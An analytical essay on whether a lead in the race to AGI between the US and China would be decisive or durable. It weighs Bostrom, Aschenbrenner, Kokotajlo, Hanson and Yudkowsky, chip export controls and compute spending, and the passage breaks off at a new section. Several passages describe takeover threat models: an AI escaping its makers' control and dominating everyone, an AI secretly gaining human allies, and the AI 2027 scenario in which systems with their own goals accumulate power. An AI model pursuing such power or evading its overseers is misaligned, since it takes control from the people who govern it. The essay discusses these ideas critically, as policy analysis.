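# Is the race to AGI winner-take-all? Whether a lead in general AI would last

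## What it would mean to win the race to AGI

The race to AGI is the competition to build artificial general intelligence first, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, at least as well as they can. The main contestants are the United States and China and, within them, a handful of companies. American officials often describe the race as winner-take-all. On September 13, 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", and indicated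 that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

House Speaker Mike Johnson made a milder claim, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Rejects Calls To Slow AI Development Amid Race With China*, that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat". His claim allows for a country in second place to recover. In Trump's and Bessent's version, second place is not worth having. Whether their version is true depends on what the winner would gain and how long the winner could keep it.

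### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, ask that it do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Two of the same three authors had earlier set a higher bar. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to match the best people in every domain and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived. (On a loose enough definition, then, the race is over and nobody has noticed a winner.)

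Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Much of the talk about winning the race to AGI is really about superintelligence, because the speakers expect that AGI would soon lead to it.

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. A lead is the gap between the company, country or bloc at the frontier and the rival behind it. A lead is durable if it holds or grows after the head start that created it has ended. For example, if the leader is ahead because it began a year earlier, its lead is durable if the gap hasn't shrunk once the follower has had that extra year too. "First-mover advantage" is a weaker term that covers any benefit of being first, including one that soon disappears.

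In a winner-take-all contest, the first or best competitor gets nearly the whole prize. Web search is an example. Through the 2010s, Google handled roughly 90% of searches worldwide, while Bing, a decent product with Microsoft's wealth behind it, handled a few percent. A modest difference in quality led to an enormous difference in reward because most people want only one search engine, each search gives the operator data for improving later ones, and advertisers go where the users are. Google was not the first search engine, so the winner of such a market isn't always the first to enter it.

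Most technologies have not worked like search. The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and their companies still matter, but so do Toyota and Tesla. All developed countries now have cars, and cars did not change the balance of power among those countries.

### A market and a balance of power

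People who speak of the AI race often confuse two contests. Companies compete for a market, and the winner takes the customers and the income while its rivals lose money. States compete for power, and a state that wins, in the sense Bessent seems to intend, can impose its will on the others however much they spend on defence.

Either result can happen without the other. American companies could undercut one another until none of them made a profit, while the United States stayed far ahead of China. Or one company could capture the world market for AI without giving its home government any more control over other countries, just as the US government does not control the countries that use Google.

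States also have economic aims, which makes it less clear what counts as winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic victory and compares the economic kind to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race more strictly, as something with a definite end state. They argue that there is no GDP race, because a country that falls behind in output can catch up later. On their account, only the prospect of domination makes AI a race in the full sense.

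Companies have their own version of the winner-take-all claim. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once told prospective investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line as evidence of a belief in insurmountable leads. Even if some companies did gain such a lead, no country would necessarily have one, because the leaders could be, say, two American companies and a Chinese one.

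### Four ways to count a lead

A claim that someone is ahead in AI has to specify how the lead is measured. A lead in months is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A lead in capability is the difference in what their best systems can do today, for instance on a test. A lead in compute is the difference in the chips and data centres they use to train and run AI models, and a lead in income is the difference in what customers pay them.

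A lead measured in time and a lead measured in capability can move in opposite directions. Suppose the leader's score on some test rises by 10 points a year and the follower trails by six months, a gap of 5 points. If progress then speeds up to 30 points a year and the follower closes to within three months, the gap grows to 7.5 points even though the lead in time has halved. People could cite this case as evidence either that the follower is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

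Current measures of the American lead disagree as well. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) collects several from Fortune's reporting. The United States has 74% of the world's compute, and its companies are months ahead in performance. Yet some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Chinese open models, which anyone may download and run, also made up 41% of the previous year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. That was a larger share than American models had. These downloads spread influence but bring the models' makers little direct income. The figures are snapshots and can't show a trend, but they do show a very large American lead in compute and a much smaller one in capability. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chips, also says that Chinese models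 are close to American ones in intelligence despite the American advantage in compute. It attributes this to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls, and the large-scale use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

### How the idea reached Washington

The strongest notion of winning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", defined as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". This would take much more than having the best army or the largest economy, and no state in history has achieved it.

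*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the assumptions behind racing, points out that for most of its history the AI race was not necessarily framed as a race for total domination. Politicians sometimes came close to framing it that way. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and that September President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

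American policy caught up over the next few years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared, and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how Bostrom's term itself spread among officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, along with the expectations that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a widely read essay that superintelligence would be militarily decisive.

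In late July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its cover carried the words "Winning the Race" (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025), and its first line said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. By then the meaning of winning had shifted. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, winning was a matter of market share and meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". This change in goal affected chip policy. Officials under President Biden had restricted China's access to advanced chips because they feared it would reach AGI first, while Sacks preferred to have Chinese AI running on American chips, though both sides said they were trying to win the race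 with China.

Transformer's main finding is that technology companies promoted the story of a race for years and used it to ask for things they wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned people in American intelligence of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two defence suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. In the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

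Opponents of regulation used the same argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. According to Lawfare, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements with a similar message. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government on the Action Plan, including to support looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done.

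There is solid evidence that companies used the argument, but weaker evidence of what they gained from it. A defence contract signed while they were making the argument may owe more to the product, and a governor may have other reasons for a veto. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research institutes that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. It also concedes that some of the people making the argument believe it.

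The claim that the winner takes all may still be true despite the lobbying. Firms that build flood defences profit from warnings about floods, and those warnings can still be right. But when twenty interested parties repeat the claim, their agreement counts for less than twenty independent pieces of evidence would, so the argument has to be judged on its premises.

### The five claims behind the argument

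Those premises often go unstated. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that people usually debate the race and leave the other theses as background assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do set out what racing assumes, but they put most of the difficulty into a single proposition, that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage. Taken apart, that proposition needs five things to be true together:

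1. The lead holds or grows. Amadori and colleagues describe the usual reason for expecting this: once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, better systems produce still better ones faster, and whatever gap exists at that point widens. If further improvements get hard enough to find, the follower may close the gap without doing anything clever.
2. Rivals cannot copy it. The leader has to protect its trained models and its methods against theft and imitation, and against employees who leave for a competitor. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.
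3. Rivals cannot stop it. A government that expects to lose everything has a motive to sabotage the leader's data centres, or to start a war, before the leader finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of racing for this reason.
4. The leader controls its own AI. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first developer will gain overwhelming power the "dominance doctrine", and they identify control as the point where its supporters part from people who expect superintelligence to end in human extinction. If control fails, the country that came first has not won. Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI might then dominate everyone, its makers included.
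5. Capability converts into power. Superior thinking has to become superior weapons, production or leverage, and it has to do so against states with nuclear arsenals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the test specific: superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence.

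The company version of the argument is less demanding. The lead must still last and rivals must still fail to copy it, but the leading company doesn't have to be able to survive a missile strike, and its lead has to produce income rather than military power.

Suppose someone finds each of the five claims quite likely, at 80%, and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. At 90% each the answer is 59%, and at 60% each it is 8%. So a person can find every step of the argument plausible and still, on these assumptions, expect it to fail. (A one-in-three chance that a rival will dominate the world would alarm any government, so the figure does not settle what policy should be.)

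The product is only an illustration, partly because it depends on how many claims the argument is split into. Ten claims at 80% each would give 11%, even if they made the same argument in smaller steps. The bigger problem is that the five claims are not independent. The joint chance could be as high as 80% if they tended to hold or fail together, or as low as zero if each failed in a different fifth of the possible futures, since every future would then have one claim that failed.

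An intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research rapidly accelerates progress, seems to both help and hurt the leader. It would widen the lead and leave rivals little time to copy the leader's advances or intervene, but it would also leave the leader little time to check that each new system still did what its makers wanted. Astral Codex Ten describes the extreme case, in which an AI goes overnight from slightly above human level to godlike powers. The race would then have a winner, but the developers would have no chance to debug the system along the way.

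## The view that a small lead in AI research becomes decisive

People who expect a small lead to become decisive believe that once AI systems do the research, a head start of a few months, which ordinarily matters little, could amount to years or decades of progress. Coming first would matter most if AI became vastly superhuman overnight, but few of them rely on a leap that fast. They disagree about how sudden the change has to be and how the leader would stop others from copying its work.

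### Bostrom's comparison of speed and lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from about human level to far beyond it, with the leading project's head start over the next one. If the takeoff is shorter than the head start, the leading project completes its takeoff before the next project begins its own.

If takeoff lasts a week, a project with a six-month lead will have a superintelligence for almost half a year before its closest rival begins its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, that lead is only a twentieth of the total, and the two projects will be at nearly the same stage. As a guide to the likely lag between projects, Bostrom looked at nuclear weapons and rockets, which different countries first built years and sometimes decades apart. A takeoff of days would easily finish within a gap that long, but one of months or years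 might not.

So a lot depends on speed, and Bostrom thought a takeoff would more likely take somewhere between minutes and a few years than decades or centuries. He treated the rate at which an AI improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from people. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself, so every improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, sets out this argument, although its author doesn't think it is sound.

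*The polarity problem*, a draft on how likely a single winner is, describes how finishing first could lead to control. An AI that sought power and had enough of it would presumably use it to keep other systems from reaching the same level, and systems at an early stage could not defend themselves. Bostrom concluded that, unless the projects had joined forces beforehand, one of them would probably go through the takeoff alone and could then become a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

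The project would have to grow a great deal, though. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Grace questioned how the world would be taken by surprise, since most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

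### Aschenbrenner's step from research to armies

Bostrom wrote about projects in general. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the United States and China and tried to show how a lead in research would turn into victory.

The argument begins with billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how large a technological gap it takes to win a war outright. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, had dug in, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. The coalition had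 guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, all of which the Iraqis could understand. He counts this as a lead of 20 to 30 years.

If a century of progress takes ten years, a country with a lead of two or three years is twenty or thirty years ahead at the old pace, which was the coalition's advantage over Iraq. Aschenbrenner likewise says that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

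But the popular version of his argument is about a lead of months, and at that pace a three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years. For the shorter lead he relies on the intelligence explosion, during which a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then be enough on their own, before anyone had deployed them widely, because they could disable a rival's forces by hacking them or design drones and bioweapons that threatened its leaders and population. He is less sure of this, writing that a couple of years of lead "would mean complete dominance" but that a lead of months is "plausibly" decisive if the explosion is rapid. He applies the conclusion even to nuclear powers, arguing that better sensors would find their submarines, tiny drones would sabotage their launchers, and mass-produced interceptors would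 stop the remaining missiles.

One weakness of the Gulf War comparison is that the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, while a lead in research produces designs. Aschenbrenner expects robots to close this gap, with factories that multiply quickly, economic growth of tens of percent a year, and drones by the billion. He admits that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow all this down. If it took two years to get from a design to an army, a rival six months behind would have its own superintelligence for a year and a half before the leader's new army existed. The leader would still be ahead, but its opponent would no longer be helpless. The argument that a lead of months is decisive therefore depends heavily on the hacking scenario, the one route that needs hardly any factories.

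Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to have a bigger lead than it would need just to win, so that it could pause during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. A two-year lead would leave room for a six-month pause, but a two-month lead would not.

### How the forecasts have held up

Aschenbrenner expected the early automation of software engineering, and it has happened. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company filing reported by Infobae. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his date for AGI as about 2027, with superintelligence roughly a year later. Those dates have not yet arrived.

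He was right about the main point on China. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as at best level with those of second-tier American companies, but warned against complacency because China had a clear way to catch up. By 2026 even Anthropic described Chinese models as close to American ones in intelligence.

The way it happened doesn't match his account as well. He thought China might simply outbuild the United States in giant data centres, and so far it hasn't, given the large American lead in compute. He also feared that spies would steal the key algorithms, or the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model. Anthropic's explanation of the narrow gap relies partly on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which a follower can do with answers that the leader sells to customers. (Theft may have happened as well.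 A successful thief wouldn't announce it.)

Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to give Western companies, by default, an advantage equal to a training cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. If Chinese developers have come close with far less compute, an advantage of that size cannot have lasted. That would count against his default expectation but support his warning that the advantage would disappear unless the companies improved their security. Nobody has yet tested the military claims.

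### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Many people who doubt that the race will have a single winner picture AI as another Industrial Revolution, ten to a hundred times faster but still gradual, with progress spread over many companies and countries. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted this picture and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

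The argument starts from how quickly military technology went out of date in the industrial era. One iron-hulled steamship of 1860 could have beaten the best fleets of 1850 combined. Aircraft thirty years newer than their opponents would have been limited only by how much ammunition they carried. Kokotajlo thought that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, could probably have defeated the whole world. (One reader objected that its industry would soon have stalled because it needed trading partners that did not exist in 1910.) If thirty years was a decisive lead then, and progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, which is a lead technology companies often have.

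Kokotajlo also cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which had come up in Grace's reading group as an example of a few hundred men with better technology defeating millions. Other participants replied that the Spaniards had benefited from disease, taking rulers hostage, and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions. That seems fair for an AI acting in secret, but it is less convincing for a government, because other states could detect the threat early and would have reason to unite against it.

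Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how one project could get ahead of everyone else even though the rest of the world, taken together, discovers far more. Anyone can use a published idea, but only its discoverer can use a hidden one. Since every project can use the public ideas, the one with the largest private hoard has the most ideas to work with, and it can stay ahead even if it makes only a small part of the world's discoveries. Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks much more than a single company does. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

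Christiano disagreed, arguing that projects use one another's private advances by buying and selling, and that they need chips and energy from the wider economy. In a boom, a project that traded would therefore outgrow one that kept everything in house. Another commenter suggested that a project could get around this by selling its service while hiding its method, as Google does with search.

The most damaging criticism came from Kokotajlo, who later reviewed the argument and found a mistake that the commenters had missed. The mistake was to confuse a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers 10 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival discovers 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret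 ideas, which would be hard to accumulate if most of the ideas it uses are public ones that help its rivals just as much.

Kokotajlo compared this to two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows while the gap in time stays at three seconds. If a tailwind supplies most of the acceleration for both, the gap in time shrinks.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough for a decisive advantage, and that such leads are common. He no longer believed that the leader would probably keep such a lead through several years of fast progress. Even that may concede too much. When a reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the number of secret ideas rather than the time gap, he answered "Maybe". If so, a leader with enough secret ideas could win even if rivals were about to catch up, as long as it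 acted before they did.

Kokotajlo also wrote in the review that a single company responsible for 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would likely be big enough for its lead to become decisive. That condition is much harder to meet than being a few months ahead.

### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with Scott Alexander and others, describes such a leader. OpenBrain, an invented American company, has rivals three to nine months behind it. It concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both its American competitors and China, whose leading company is DeepCent. According to the scenario's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, by the middle of 2027 OpenBrain's systems have automated most of its research and made progress ten times faster. They then produce Agent-4, an AI researcher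 better than any human.

When research runs at ten times the normal speed, a company's three-month lead is equivalent to two and a half years of ordinary research. Each side in the story therefore has a strong reason not to lose even a few weeks. China is only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, which pushes the United States to carry on despite warning signs that its AI has goals of its own. The country in the lead can still lose, even though its lead is real and valuable, because people hand more and more authority to AI systems that seem trustworthy, until the systems have enough power to do without people.

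The scenario adds little evidence that a lead would be decisive, because its outcome follows largely from its assumptions about the gap between the companies and the speed of research. It is more useful for showing how the race feels from the inside to people who accept those premises. Someone who runs war games based on the scenario has since said that the leading companies were closer together than it assumed, but that a lead of a couple of months for one of them was still a reasonable guess.

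### Hanson's objection

The main objection to all these arguments predates them. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it for weeks on a shared blog, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself from insignificance to overwhelming superiority, a process he called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

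Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors judging a company called UberTool. The company claims to have found a set of tools that can improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to suddenly take over most industries. Hanson compared this with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could be tools for making better tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had as good a head start as anyone on building an UberTool, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

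Hanson thought an AI system's abilities would come mostly from its content, meaning the many separate things it had learned or its makers had put into it, and only a little from its overall design. Developers who shared standards could trade content and benefit from each other's work, so the whole industry might advance quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a single project would need a series of deep insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was far from enough. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he compared its lone project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who invents industry by himself and then waves it about in the town square.

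Yudkowsky replied that AIs wouldn't be able to trade in this way. Even two AIs running the same code would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, and would in effect write their thoughts in different languages. The barrier would be higher between AIs of different designs. An AI could rewrite its own code far more easily than it could turn the improvement into something a differently built AI could use, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them. Any AIs clever enough to overcome this barrier would already be clever enough to do AI research, so the explosion should have started by then. He added that if the AIs did manage to share everything, they would leave humanity behind together, since people can't install upgrades.

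They also disagreed about whether people's expectations could make the race winner-take-all. Hanson warned that people can turn almost any technology into a total war by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky thought it depended on how the technology progresses. Where progress is smooth, he argued, nobody wins everything even if nobody shares. Where it is steep, the leader wins unless the participants share, and Hanson's warning applies. Where progress comes in sudden jumps, one more discovery can give somebody the option of taking over the world, however much everyone has shared up to then. Yudkowsky put AI in this last group. Hanson replied that showing AI to be so unlike every earlier technology would take "a damn good additional argument", and that he hadn't yet heard one.

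Eighteen years later, both positions look somewhat weaker. Distillation does what Yudkowsky thought would be difficult, because a model trained on another model's answers picks up some of its skill, even if the two differ internally. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, which roughly describes how developers now train language models. He also said, though, that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and training on the internet's text is one way to do that. Hanson expected uploaded human brains to come before other kinds of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this is partly why Christiano has replaced him as the main defender of gradual progress.

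The evidence so far favors Hanson on whether a small lead becomes decisive, since several companies in two countries have stayed within months of one another. But Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen once AI can do AI research on its own, and a close race before that point is compatible with his prediction.

### What the leader has to keep secret

The view depends most on the assumption that the leader can keep its best systems and methods to itself. How long it must do this depends on the speed of the takeoff. In Bostrom's fastest case, a secret needs to last only days, so an ordinary lag in research would protect it. In Kokotajlo's gradual case, the leader has to keep its secrets for years while it employs thousands of people and buys from half the economy. It also has to earn money, and if it sells access to its best model, rivals get the answers they need for distillation. It could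 hold that model back, but then it would need another source of money.

Aschenbrenner points out that a rival who stole a single copy of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might go through it faster by taking less care. In 2024 he judged that security at the American companies was so poor that it was "trivial for China to infiltrate" them. If he was right, the United States was in no position to keep the lead he thought would decide the century.

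## The view that computing power and investment make a lead last

Some people who expect the American lead to last put less weight on secrets than on chips, data centres and the money to buy more of them. These are much harder to copy than ideas, and a rival that steals an algorithm still needs hardware to run it. These people expect the leader to stay ahead, and perhaps to pull further away, for as long as it has more compute than its rival, rather than to win at a single moment.

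### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes this case at length. It describes a continuing contest with no point at which one side has won for good. The sides compete to have the most capable models, put them to best use at home, sell them most widely abroad, and stay politically stable while the economy changes. Anthropic ranks capability first, but concedes that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

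The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and on access to its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, loopholes in the controls have stayed open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba have spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

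In the first version of this view, a lead lasts because the advantage from compute compounds. A company with more compute can run more experiments and so find more ways to get better results from the same chips. Those discoveries go into better models, which now help with the research, so the next round goes faster. A follower can make discoveries too, but Anthropic argues that they multiply compute rather than replace it. For example, a trick that doubles what each chip can do is worth 100 extra chips to a company that has 100, but only ten to a company that has ten.

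A lead would also reinforce itself through income, since better models earn more and the income buys more chips. Anthropic lists revenue and capital as separate American advantages, but RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) includes reinvestment in its version of the argument, and the think tank CNAS (2025) also expects a "self-reinforcing cycle". China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

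Spending gives less support to the idea of a widening gap. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology giants will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for four Chinese ones. That is a ratio of about 7.5 to one. But by some estimates the Chinese total is growing by more than 80% a year and the American one by roughly 76%, so the ratio is holding steady or slightly shrinking. (A dollar also buys less compute in China, where companies can't legally import the best chips.)

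Anthropic has a commercial stake in the argument. It asks the government for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which would hold back some of its cheapest competitors, and for support in exporting American AI, which would help it sell abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up, a claim that should be judged on the evidence about chips.

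### How many chips China can get

Chinese developers get their chips from domestic factories, from smugglers, and from foreign data centres that rent them out by the hour.

China's production of AI chips is far behind America's. Anthropic cites an analysis of the roadmaps of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Based on those plans, Huawei is projected to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would halve even if Huawei's output stayed the same, provided Nvidia's doubled. The comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries, including Google and Amazon in the United States.

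China's main obstacle is chipmaking machinery. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer trying to replace foreign suppliers, produces fewer usable chips per batch, and that those chips perform worse. The best factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with very short wavelengths of light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has ever made the machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Anthropic adds that China can't yet produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

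Chinese companies have made up part of their chip shortfall through smuggling and renting. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting was easier because it was apparently legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the biggest importers of AI chips. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in Southeast Asia.

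In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule which it said was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced American chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is very low for training a leading model, since OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2023, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The rule is not a complete ban, since officials will decide on licences case by case, as The Legal 500's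 *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The first reports suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes people familiar with two of them, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI has missed its November date for a new flagship model, and the rule could delay the launch into 2027. Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, so American companies may end up using some of the chips that China loses.

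This evidence is still thin, because the sources are anonymous, they spoke a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's delay is a forecast. One source attributed Z.AI's missed date partly to better American defences against distillation, so the missed date is as much evidence that copying mattered as that chips did. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. Chan testified to Congress in April that Chinese companies have used such efficiency to cope with having fewer and weaker chips.

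The controls may also help China's chip industry in the long run. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, argues that letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off, because it drew business away from China's own chip plants. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba now expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Beijing seems willing to forgo foreign chips for the sake of independence. NDTV reported in September that the government had avoided buying Nvidia's H200, which Trump was open to selling. Anthropic replies that China spent heavily on chips for years before the controls began, with little success at the cutting edge. More customers would bring Huawei more money, but that would not get it ASML's machines.

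The export controls could end for political reasons before Chinese engineering makes them ineffective. China dominates the supply of rare earths, the metals used in missiles and drones, and has already used this position to block one proposed expansion of American sanctions. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate that the American advantage in compute could range from 1.7 times to 30 times, depending on export policy. The gap looks secure for the next year or two as long as Washington wants to keep it, but nobody has good grounds for extending that forecast to 2035.

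### What a ninefold advantage would buy

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than the few months by which American models are ahead.

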